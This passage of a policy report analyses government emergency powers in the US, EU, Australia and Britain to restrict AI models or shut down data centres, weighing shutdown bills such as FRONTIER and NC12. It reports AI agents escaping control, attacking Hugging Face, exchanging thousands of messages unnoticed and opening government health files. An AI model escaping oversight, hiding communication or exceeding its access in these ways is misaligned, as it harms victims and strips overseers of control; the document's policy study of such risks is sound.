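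The Act provides a stronger legal basis for collecting information. President Biden used a separate part of it to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called his order overreach, and it has since been rescinded, but it is a useful precedent for asking a developer where copies of a model are running.

The Act's greatest practical weakness is that most of it expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress doesn't always do so in time. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reports that most of its powers, including the power to issue priority orders, lapsed on 30 September 2025. They didn't return until November. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), became law in September as part of a stopgap funding measure and runs to 11 December 2026. A plan that depends on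 the Act needs a fallback for periods when it isn't in force.

Congress is also considering a longer renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the Act by five years and change its terms. According to the text on the website Bill Sponsor, the bill would generally limit control over the civilian market to one year. That is more than enough time for an emergency response, but the bill also lists qualifying emergencies, such as declared disasters and public health emergencies. Congress should make sure that the list covers AI emergencies.

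A few provisions of the Defense Production Act never expire, including one that allows "voluntary agreements", under which competing companies can plan together with the government and have some protection from antitrust law. Frontier developers and cloud providers could use such an agreement to settle how they would trace and suspend an agent that moves from one provider to another. But they would need to have it ready before an emergency. When Trump invoked this provision for munitions in June 2026, a defence official had been working on an agreement since about September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

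### Foreign threats and wartime networks

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act works much faster but requires a foreign connection. The president must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If a foreign gang rented American servers to run an attack, the Treasury could freeze its accounts within a day, and the cloud provider would have to stop serving it. The president would not need to declare a new emergency in that case, because President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and his successors have renewed it.

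The same law would give the president almost no power to act against an American company whose model escaped from a data centre in Virginia, because there would be no foreign threat and perhaps no foreign property. If the escaped agents then rented servers themselves with stolen credentials, officials would also struggle to establish whose property they were freezing, because sanctions name people or companies, not AI agents.

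Foreign models raise a harder legal question. In 2024 the Commerce Department used powers based on this Act to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, so the Act clearly can be used against foreign software. But it doesn't let a president regulate the import or export of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. Someone who shares a foreign open-weight model could argue that a file of numbers is information, like a book, while the government would argue that it is a working tool, like antivirus software. Neither argument is obviously wrong. However, the Supreme Court recently struck down most of the emergency tariffs that Trump had imposed under the same Act, which suggests that the government can't assume courts will read its powers broadly.

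Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks most like an off switch. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control, with compensation. In lesser emergencies he can close radio stations but not wire networks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes these powers as little used and "nebulous".

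Almost every data centre depends on cables, so an order to a network operator could disconnect one. Lawyers could dispute whether the data centre itself is a facility for wire communication. The definition includes equipment and services incidental to sending messages, and a government lawyer could stretch that to cover servers that answer users' questions. Covering a training run that exchanges no data with anyone outside the building would be much harder.

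The power requires war or a threat of war, which rightly rules it out for most AI emergencies. To use it against AI agents of uncertain origin, a president would have to announce that the country faced a threat of war. Another government might take the announcement literally, and the US-China incident channel is meant to prevent that kind of misunderstanding.

### Federal directives and state governors

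Federal cyber directives are the fastest of the American powers, but they mostly bind the government itself. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to act against a threat to their systems. On a Sunday night in December 2020, after hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds network software, it ordered agencies to disconnect the affected products and report back by noon on Monday. CISA could respond to a compromised AI service in the same way, but it has no such power over the developer or private customers.

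Some regulators can issue urgent security orders to private companies in their own sector. The Transportation Security Administration issued its first cybersecurity directive for pipelines about three weeks after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021. Another directive would probably be quicker, and could, for example, require a pipeline company to remove an AI agent from its control room. But these orders protect the likely victims of an AI system, and no federal agency has a comparable power over data centres in general.

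State governors have the broadest powers on paper. The Cato Institute notes that many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and many let the governor suspend regulatory laws, restrict movement and commandeer private property. California's law lists cyberterrorism as an example. A governor with an order drafted in advance could probably close a data centre in the state within hours, and could perhaps commandeer some of its machines to restore a public service.

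A state governor's emergency powers have a much more limited reach. If the Governor of Virginia closed a data centre, the developer's cloud service might automatically move the model to Oregon, because cloud services are built to survive the loss of a building. An order to withdraw the model everywhere would invite a challenge on the ground that one state can't regulate the whole country's commerce. Courts and voters have also narrowed governors' emergency powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them, though 21 days would still be enough to contain most escapes.

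A governor also knows less about the targeted data centre than anyone else with a comparable power. Few states employ anyone who could say which customers would lose service if a given data centre were shut down, and some of those customers might be hospitals in other states. A governor who wants to be able to use this power should at least ask data centre operators for this information in advance.

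### The European Union: from alert to withdrawal

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Through the European AI Office, it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. This is the most direct power over a model in any of the three jurisdictions.

The process may start with a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office can also start the process using its own information, such as an incident report. The Office informs the board that represents the member states, requests documents from the provider, and may evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. It then hears from the provider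 before the Commission decides what to ask of it.

The Act sets few deadlines for the Commission, so the times below are estimates, except for the hearing, for which the provider normally gets at least ten working days.

| Step | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Check the alert and inform the board | 1–2 weeks | 1 day |
| Obtain information from the provider | 2–4 weeks | 1–2 days |
| Evaluate the model | 4–12 weeks | 0–5 days |
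| Hear the provider | 2 weeks | 0–1 day |
| Adopt the decision | 1–4 weeks | 1–2 days |
| **Total** | **10–24 weeks** | **3–11 days** |

The urgent estimate assumes that officials can shorten or skip the hearing and skip the evaluation. EU law allows them to shorten or skip the hearing if the decision is too urgent to wait, on grounds of health, safety or the public interest. Whether they can skip the evaluation is less certain. The Act says that the Commission may request mitigation measures where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but it attaches no such condition to restricting or withdrawing a model. Read literally, it requires less evidence for these more drastic steps. The Commission could rely on that wording in an emergency, but the provider would answer that lawmakers can't have meant it and that withdrawing a model without an evaluation is disproportionate.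 The Commission would be wise to settle its interpretation before an emergency.

Even then, the Commission can only "request" the measure. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a large developer will normally comply. But a fine takes time to impose, and it doesn't help if the provider has lost control of the model and can't withdraw it. The Commission has no power under these rules to bypass the provider and direct the measure at the cloud company that hosts the model.

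These are ordinary enforcement powers, which the Commission could use in about a week if it was determined to hurry. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the Commission order interim measures when there is a risk of serious damage, and it has a separate procedure for crises that threaten public security or health. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has neither. In the first 24 hours, the AI Office could probably help most by demanding information from the developer, whose contact details it should already have.

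The rules cover only models on the EU market, so they would give the Commission little power over a model that a developer was testing internally, even in a data centre in Ireland. Withdrawing an open-weight model would remove the official download but would not stop people from running existing copies.

### What remains with the member states

Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. Closing a data centre, seizing servers or commandeering computing power would therefore fall to national police and security services, acting under emergency laws that differ among the 27 countries. French and German ministers responding to the same escaped AI agent might have quite different powers, and neither would need the European Commission's permission to use them.

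Member states also have some powers under EU law. The AI Act makes national regulators responsible for most AI *systems*, the products that companies build on top of models. If a product presents a risk, the regulator can require the company to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days, and can ban it from the national market if the company does nothing. A regulator could use these powers on a medical chatbot that recommends dangerous doses, for example. If the same company makes both the model and the product, however, the AI Office can supervise both.

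For infrastructure, the more important law is the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which covers cloud providers and data centre companies. National authorities can give these companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. But a cloud or data centre company generally answers to the country where it has its main EU establishment. If a company based in Dublin runs a data centre in Frankfurt, German officials may have to ask their Irish counterparts to give the instruction. The procedure for such requests is designed for routine supervision during office hours. Any member state with large foreign-owned data centres should agree in advance whom to contact outside those hours, or check that its own emergency law lets it act alone.

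### Australia's government assistance powers

Australia has the quickest and clearest procedure of the three. Part 3A of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lets the Minister for Home Affairs authorise a response to a serious incident that has happened, is happening or is imminent. The incident must affect, or be likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no existing regulatory system that can offer a practical and effective response. Until 2024 these powers covered only cyber incidents, but most now cover incidents of any kind.

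The minister can then authorise the head of the Home Affairs department to use any of three tools:

- An *information-gathering direction* makes a company hand over information about the incident.
- An *action direction* makes it do something, or stop doing something. The minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and that the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.
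- An *intervention request* sends in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to do the work. Its staff can copy or delete data, alter programs, and disconnect or remove computers. This is available only for cyber incidents, only if a direction wouldn't be enough, and only if the prime minister and the defence minister agree.

The law suits a fast-moving event unusually well. The minister can give the authorisation by phone and put it in writing within 48 hours. A company facing an action direction normally gets 24 hours to comment on a draft, but the minister can skip this step if the delay would defeat the direction's purpose. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days and can be followed by another. Breaking an action direction carries up to two years in prison, compared with three months for breaking British emergency regulations.

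The condition that a company be "unwilling or unable" could be hard to meet in an AI emergency. A developer might assure the minister that it has stopped every copy of an escaped agent, and officials might not believe it. If the company is cooperative but mistaken, it doesn't look unwilling, and officials may not have the evidence to show that it is unable. The sensible course is to use the information power, which has no such condition, to demand logs that would show whether any copies are still running.

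The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Government Assistance* describes Australia's powers as a last resort. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that companies can't challenge decisions to use them under Australia's main judicial review statute. Companies could still go to the High Court under the constitution, but that route is slower and narrower. Parliament's intelligence committee receives a report on how officials used the powers in a cyber incident. This limited oversight seems fair for a 20-day power, although a company that lost a week's business because of a false alarm might disagree.

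Section 32 of the same Act also lets the minister direct an infrastructure operator before any incident, if something that somebody might do, or fail to do, would harm security. The minister might use this power on a data centre that hosts a dangerous model with poor safeguards. But the minister must first negotiate in good faith, obtain an adverse security assessment and consult state ministers. The company normally gets at least 28 days to respond, or less if the matter is urgent, so the power is better suited to dangers that develop slowly.

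### Does the Act miss AI?

In *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors argue that these powers have a serious gap. They say that the Act doesn't treat frontier AI computing and the running of models as a distinct source of risk, and that the government should bring large computing providers and essential AI services clearly within it.

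They are largely right about the Act's everyday duties. A data centre counts as a critical asset only if it is used wholly or mainly to handle important data for a government or for another critical infrastructure operator, and only if its owner knows this. A data centre that trains AI models for one company would not qualify, even if it were the largest in the country, so its owner would have no duty under these rules to plan for emergencies or report incidents.

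Once an incident threatens one critical asset, the minister can also authorise directions about any other asset that relates to a critical infrastructure sector, even if that asset is not itself critical. One of the 11 sectors is data storage and processing, and the Act defines a data processing service as little more than a commercial service that uses a computer. A chatbot or a rented AI model fits that description quite easily. So if an AI agent were attacking the electricity grid, the minister could probably direct the company that hosts the agent, as well as the grid operator.

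This leaves two important gaps. First, a model that a company runs only for its own staff isn't a commercial service, so the minister could reach it only through a commercial host, if there is one. Second, none of these powers is available unless a critical asset is under threat. Grundy and Sadler give the example of an AI system that coaches someone through making a biological weapon. Nobody has broken into anything, so the Signals Directorate couldn't intervene, and the minister couldn't give directions until the plot threatened a hospital or another critical asset.

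The Medicare breach, in which an OpenAI agent opened files on a government health portal, shows a third gap. An asset owned by the federal government isn't a critical infrastructure asset unless the minister declares or prescribes it. The minister can make declarations in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the portal's systems are covered. If they aren't, a breach of a national health scheme could fall outside the critical infrastructure law unless it also affected a commercial data centre that hosted the data. The Medicare breach probably caused too little harm to qualify anyway, but a more serious breach might cause enough.

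Grundy and Sadler mainly propose a dedicated AI crisis plan, of which the legal changes are only one part. Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, leaves AI incidents to the government's existing crisis framework, which assigns a leader to each listed hazard. AI isn't on the list, so Grundy and Sadler expect officials to fall back on the arrangements for cyberattacks and involve the wrong people. They say China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

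The best argument for an Australian AI emergency plan is that AI developers and data centre operators don't know the country's emergency managers, and they shouldn't meet for the first time during a crisis. The plan would record who can authorise each step, such as restricting access to a model or isolating a system, and what else would stop working as a result. None of this requires a new law. Writing the plan as a short annex to the existing framework would mostly answer the objection that a separate plan for every new technology leaves officials with plans they never open.

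The *National Emergency Declaration Act 2020* would add little. The Governor-General can declare an emergency on the prime minister's advice if an event is causing, or is likely to cause, harm of national significance. A declaration lets ministers suspend some paperwork and makes it easier to use powers in other laws, but does not itself let them direct a company. Its main effect on AI infrastructure is that the minister no longer has to show a risk of serious prejudice to the country, which is one of the conditions for using the assistance powers. An event grave enough for a declaration would nearly always meet that condition anyway, so in the first hours officials would do better to go straight to the assistance powers.

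### Within a day, within a week, or not at all

The times in the table are for cases where officials have already prepared the paperwork and the country can enforce orders against the company. Few governments could meet these times without practice.

| | Within 24 hours | Within a week | Not at all, or very doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Put urgent public work first at a cloud provider; freeze a foreign attacker's accounts; stop federal agencies using a model; close a data centre, by order of a state governor | Obtain information from a developer; perhaps divert a data centre's machines from a model | Order an American developer to withdraw a model because it is dangerous |
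| European Union | Demand information from a developer; use national emergency laws against a data centre | Ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, if the Commission takes every shortcut | Commission orders to data centres or cloud providers; action against a model not on the EU market |
| Australia | Demand information; direct an infrastructure operator or, probably, a commercial AI host; send in the Signals Directorate | Direct a company whose legal status is in doubt | Act where no critical asset is threatened; stop a model running abroad |

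For other countries, the gap in US powers matters most, because most frontier developers and many of their largest data centres are in the United States. Suppose a US developer is testing an unreleased model internally, and an employee warns that the model is about to escape. The European Commission can't act, because the model isn't on the European market. Australia could prepare its own infrastructure but couldn't stop the model. The US government could ask questions and apply pressure, but it would have to base any order to stop the model on a law written for military supplies, which might have expired.

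## Should governments be able to order an AI system or data centre shut down?

A shutdown power lets a government order a company to restrict or switch off an AI model, an AI service or a data centre. British ministers could probably give such an order under the Civil Contingencies Act, but no US law clearly lets the government stop an American developer from running a dangerous model. In 2026 legislators in both countries proposed specific shutdown powers. The American bill would apply to developers, wherever their models run, while the most detailed British proposal would apply to data centres, regardless of who owns the models inside them.

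### The FRONTIER bill

Six members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release or internal use of the model, if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk".

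The bill takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's SB 53, including the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It adds help with cyber weapons to California's list of dangerous conduct. "Imminent" means present or impending, so the secretary can act before any harm occurs.

The secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

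The 45 days given in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office is the maximum length of a provisional order. The order lapses seven days after a hearing decision if that comes sooner. A developer that requests a hearing on the first day must get a decision by day 30, so the order ends by day 37 unless the secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

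The secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or make it apply only while certain safeguards are missing. For instance, a developer might be allowed to keep a model running for hospitals but have to stop testing its hacking skills on machines with internet access.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so it could afford to pay. The criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison, would probably deter its executives more.

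Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He likes that it leaves technical judgements to licensed outside assessors instead of writing them into law. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an assessor, so a smaller company could train an equally dangerous model with no outsider obliged to warn anyone.

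The bill also does little to establish the office behind this power, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues. A new under secretary for AI security would advise on orders, but the secretary could ignore the advice, and the bill has no section on paying for staff.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as being before a House committee in September. Congress had passed no law of this kind by late November, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

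### Two British amendments

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with help from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Eleven other MPs signed it, including George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. The amendment, set out in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers create a shutdown power later through regulations.

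The technology secretary could then order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in it, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer system, that the AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". That term covers a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The definition sets no numerical thresholds, so a minister could act on less than the American bill requires.

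Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed such a power in the House of Lords. It would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres too if national security was under threat, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. He called it a "vital safety net", and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* adds that he meant it only as a last resort.

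| | NC12 (Sobel) | Clement-Jones amendment | FRONTIER bill, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of state | The government | Secretary of commerce |
| Finding | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | A national security threat | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary view is enough at first |
| Whom it binds | Data centre operators in the UK | AI systems and data centres in the UK | A frontier developer, its affiliates, and anyone knowingly acting with them |
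| How long | No limit; the operator must meet conditions before restarting | Not reported | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Review | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court, for enforcement action | Not reported | Hearing in the Commerce Department; federal court, for final orders |
| Penalties | A new offence, with the penalty left open | Not reported | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison if wilful |

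Both sets of review rights have gaps. NC12 gives operators a specific right to go to the High Court only when officials close premises or switch off systems to enforce the rules. To challenge the minister's initial shutdown order, operators would presumably have to seek ordinary judicial review. Under the American bill, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order is issued. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse, it seems that no court would ever consider whether it was justified.

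The British government opposes a power to order shutdowns. The Commons hadn't considered NC12 by 3 June, and by September the Bill was in the Lords, where Clement-Jones was still asking for a shutdown power. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government rejected the proposals that month because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model was available or developed abroad. In October the government tabled its own clause on investigating AI incidents instead. The Bill was not yet law at the end of November, and neither shutdown amendment is likely to be part of it.

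### When stopping the model is the only remedy

The case for a shutdown power has four premises:

1. In some AI emergencies, only stopping a model or its computers would limit the harm.
2. Existing powers can't do this in time.
3. An order to stop would work.
4. The benefits would exceed the damage the order does and the risk of abuse.

In support of the first premise, Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", as ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports. A less extreme harm, such as a long attack on the electricity grid, would be enough for the premise to hold.

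Sceptics can fairly reply that none of the publicly known incidents of 2026 needed a shutdown order. The attack on Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Victims can often protect themselves by cutting a connection or cancelling stolen passwords, and a developer that learns what its model is doing will usually stop it without an order.

But victims can't protect themselves as easily when there are many of them. If an agent is attacking 1,000 organisations, defending them takes 1,000 separate decisions by people of varying competence, many of them off duty, while stopping the agent may take only one. And when a model is teaching its users to make weapons, there may be no victim to warn. The first premise therefore holds, but only in a small set of cases. In most of those the developer would cooperate, so the power is mainly needed when a developer refuses,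 disputes the danger, or wrongly believes it has stopped every copy.

### Powers that governments already have

In Britain, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act already lets ministers restrict a model or close a data centre, and they could do so within hours if they kept a draft order on file. Britain mostly lacks preparation. If a data centre isn't already equipped to isolate one customer's servers, emergency regulations can't change that overnight.

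NC12 would deal with this better than any existing law. It would require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Before restarting, operators would also have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat. The new offence covers breaches of these duties but does not clearly cover refusing a shutdown order, so the regulations would have to fix that. Parliament could adopt the duties without creating any new power to order shutdowns, and the government's argument about foreign models does not count against them.

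The premise is much stronger in the United States, although the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to restrict two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Rep. Liccardo's office, members of both parties wrote to the commerce secretary to ask what legal authority he had used, how officials had evaluated the models and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access. They thought the action could substantially restrict the use of advanced models and set a precedent for others.

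So existing law can sometimes apply to a model. But export controls mainly govern who may receive a technology, so they may not stop a company from running its own model domestically. A purpose-built law would also answer the lawmakers' questions in advance. The FRONTIER bill requires every order to state its reasons, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders under vaguer laws, but the wording may be too broad, since it covers any action with the "effect" of limiting a model's deployment. If CISA told federal agencies to disconnect a compromised AI service because it posed such a risk, the developer could argue that the instruction was unlawful, and agencies would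 lose their fastest tool. Congress should add an exception for agencies protecting their own systems. State governors appear to keep their emergency powers, since the rule applies only to federal officials.

### Copies abroad and open-weight models

The British government disputes the third premise, that an order would work. Its objection is a good argument against blocking British users' access to a model that runs in Virginia, because users could reach the model through a foreign connection and the block wouldn't affect an attacker in another country.

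The objection is less convincing when the dangerous copy is running in Britain. If an agent in a Slough data centre is attacking hospitals, closing its servers stops that copy, and no foreign government can do it as directly. The agent may restart elsewhere, but if that takes six hours, the hospitals can use the time to disconnect. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, makes the related argument that a country that can't shut down AI systems on its own soil isn't truly sovereign over AI.

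Miotti also says NC12 would help if somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but the text doesn't support this. It covers an AI system only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the providers of essential services, can use it. This excludes a model that a company keeps to itself and a criminal gang's private copy on rented servers. These are two of the most likely sources of an emergency, and a redraft should cover both.

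The UK government's point that a model may be developed abroad is an argument for a US shutdown power, since most frontier developers are American. A FRONTIER order would bind the developer and its affiliates, so a US company couldn't avoid it by moving the model to its Irish subsidiary. In an emergency, the UK's best option might be to give the US government the evidence for such an order.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an order also covers modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer and people connected with the developer. It would not stop an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights from using the model or, in practice, someone who had stolen them.

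For these models, the useful orders are those to the sites that distribute the weights and the cloud companies that rent out the chips. Such orders would not reach anyone who owns suitable hardware, but a large model needs dozens of expensive chips, so many of the people running one will be renting. The third premise is therefore true of a model that only its developer holds, partly true of one on commercial servers, and false of one already on thousands of private machines. A government should find out which case it faces before it switches anything off.

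### The damage a shutdown does

A shutdown might interrupt hospitals, banks and emergency call centres that depend on a model. Under the formula for weighing false alarms, the order is worth giving if the probability of real danger is above L/(B + L), where L is the cost of the restriction and B is its net benefit in a real emergency. If restricting one model for a week costs $100 million and has a net benefit of $1 billion in a real emergency, the threshold is about 9%. If officials close a whole cloud region instead, at a cost of $2 billion for the same net benefit, the threshold rises to about 67%.

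This is a strong reason to prefer narrow orders, and the American bill allows them. But it doesn't require the secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work, or to consider who depends on the model. A court reviewing a final order might decide that the bill implies such a duty, but its ruling would come months too late to help a hospital that relied on the model. The bill should make the secretary list the essential services that an order will interrupt, and explain why a narrower order wouldn't work.

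Many of those services would be in other countries. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers but told ITPro that Britain's reliance on foreign technology already gives other governments an effective kill switch over its infrastructure. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells a British alternative. Still, a FRONTIER order against a popular model could cut off its British users with no warning. The secretary would have to tell Congress within three days but would not have to tell any foreign government. Calling the emergency contact points of the most affected countries an hour or two before the order takes effect would take little effort.

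### Abuse, triggers and time limits

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that emergency powers need objective triggers and time limits, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. It took a court ruling in Michigan and a popular vote in Pennsylvania to limit governors' emergency powers, and the national emergency President Trump declared in March 2020 lasted until April 2023. Officials seldom give up emergency powers early, because they get the blame if the danger returns and little credit if it doesn't.

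Governments may also be tempted to use their powers to pressure AI companies, as the US defence secretary's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic showed. An official who could also switch off a company's models would have much more leverage in such a dispute, and might never have to use the power.

The FRONTIER bill has real protections against this, including written reasons, a hearing, and a duty to lift the order once the risk has passed. But its time limits are weaker than they look, because one provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a model off for up to 405 days. A single official, whom the president can remove at will, could sign all of them. Congress would receive copies but wouldn't vote. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse within about a week unless both Houses approve them. NC12 has the weakest control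 of the three, since it would require a debate in Parliament but no vote, and sets no end date.

Cato's time limits are easier to accept than its objective triggers. A death count is the most objective trigger, but it comes too late. Some earlier warning signs are nearly as easy to check: a developer can't account for every copy of its model, somebody has stolen the weights, or an agent has broken into an outside organisation. Any of these could justify an order lasting a few days. A longer order should require a finding of severe danger, and anything beyond about 45 days should require the legislature's approval. The fourth premise is plausible with limits like these, but otherwise it depends too much on who holds the office.

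### What section 8 would have done about Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face falls below the FRONTIER bill's threshold. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is conduct the bill's definition covers, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The secretary would have had to justify an order by what the agents might do next. Hugging Face supplies models to many other organisations, so agents that could tamper with its files might do far more harm than these did. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the agents had also exchanged 70,000 messages and files unnoticed over several days. But they had shown no sign of aiming to cause damage on that scale, and the bill requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model "will" contribute to it. The secretary could perhaps have defended a provisional order, but probably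 not a final one, which requires a written finding and a hearing at which the government has to justify itself.

An order couldn't have stopped the attack itself either, because the secretary wouldn't have known whom to serve until OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July. NC12 could have helped only if the agents were running in a British data centre and the model was available to the public or essential services.

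From 20 July, though, the government would have had good reason to order OpenAI to stop hacking tests with these models until the company could show that the agents had no way out. The order would have delayed some of OpenAI's research without interrupting any public service. But section 8 requires the same finding for this modest restriction as for switching off a model that millions of people use. The bill treats loss of control as a reportable incident even if it harms nobody, so the government would have received a report of the attack but had doubtful authority to act on it.

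### Powers short of a shutdown

Lesser powers could fill that gap. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed powers that stop short of a shutdown. A government could, for example, order a developer to cut a model's internet access, suspend one risky feature, halt a type of test or stop taking new customers. Each does less damage than a shutdown if the alarm is false, so weaker evidence can justify it. A developer is also less likely to fight an order that leaves most of its business running.

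The British government has itself proposed a lesser power, though not mainly with AI in mind. Amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers direct organisations that provide essential services to stop using, remove or disable a particular supplier's products if their use creates a risk to national security. This would apply even if the supplier is outside Britain, so a minister could order power companies and banks to disconnect a foreign AI model without needing authority over its developer.

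This partly answers the government's objection to a kill switch, because the order binds British customers and works even if the model keeps running abroad. It can also work quickly. Ministers must first make regulations naming the organisations covered, but in urgent cases these can take effect at once and lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can skip consultation if it would harm national security. They can also order recipients to keep a direction secret, which might help if the suspected model can read its users' email.

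The power protects only the organisations that receive a direction, and only against threats to national security. It would not stop an agent attacking the grid from outside, because no customer is using that agent.

A sensible American law would add a lower tier to section 8. If a developer had lost control of a model, the secretary could restrict the activity that caused the problem for up to seven days, without having to find a catastrophic risk, while the developer accounted for every copy. To go further, the secretary would have to meet the existing test. Britain has less need of a new shutdown power and would gain more from adopting NC12's equipment and drills, because a minister who already has the legal authority to close part of a data centre still needs somebody there who knows how to do it.

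## Fitting AI into existing incident management

In an AI emergency, a minister might order part of a data centre to close while hospital managers, police officers, cloud engineers and the developer's staff make their own decisions, often without knowing what the others have decided. Incident management is the set of roles, procedures and information flows that lets them respond together. Emergency services have used versions of it for about 50 years. An AI plan should change it as little as possible, because the people who would carry out the plan already know it.

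### How incident management works

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days. The fire services that fought them had incompatible radios, different names for the same equipment, and no agreed way to decide who was in charge. Over the next decade they developed the Incident Command System, which the US government later made standard for every kind of emergency.

Under this system, an incident commander sets the objectives. An operations section does the work, and a planning section collects information and writes the plan. A logistics section finds people and equipment, and a finance and administration section records costs. The commander also has officers for safety, public information and liaison with outside organisations. In a small incident one person might do all these jobs.

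Each person reports to only one supervisor, who normally directs about five people. With five people under each supervisor, a commander and three levels of staff make up a structure of 156 people, and nobody has to keep track of more than five. When several agencies have legal authority over the same incident, their leaders form a "unified command" and agree on one set of objectives. AI incidents will often need this, because a health ministry, a cyber agency and the police may all have a claim to lead.

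The work runs in periods of 12 or 24 hours. Before each period, the commander sets verifiable objectives, the operations chief proposes how to meet them, and the logistics chief confirms that the staff and equipment are available. The planning section turns this into a written plan and uses the results to prepare the next one. It also keeps the shared picture, a single record of what has happened, what is uncertain and who is doing what.

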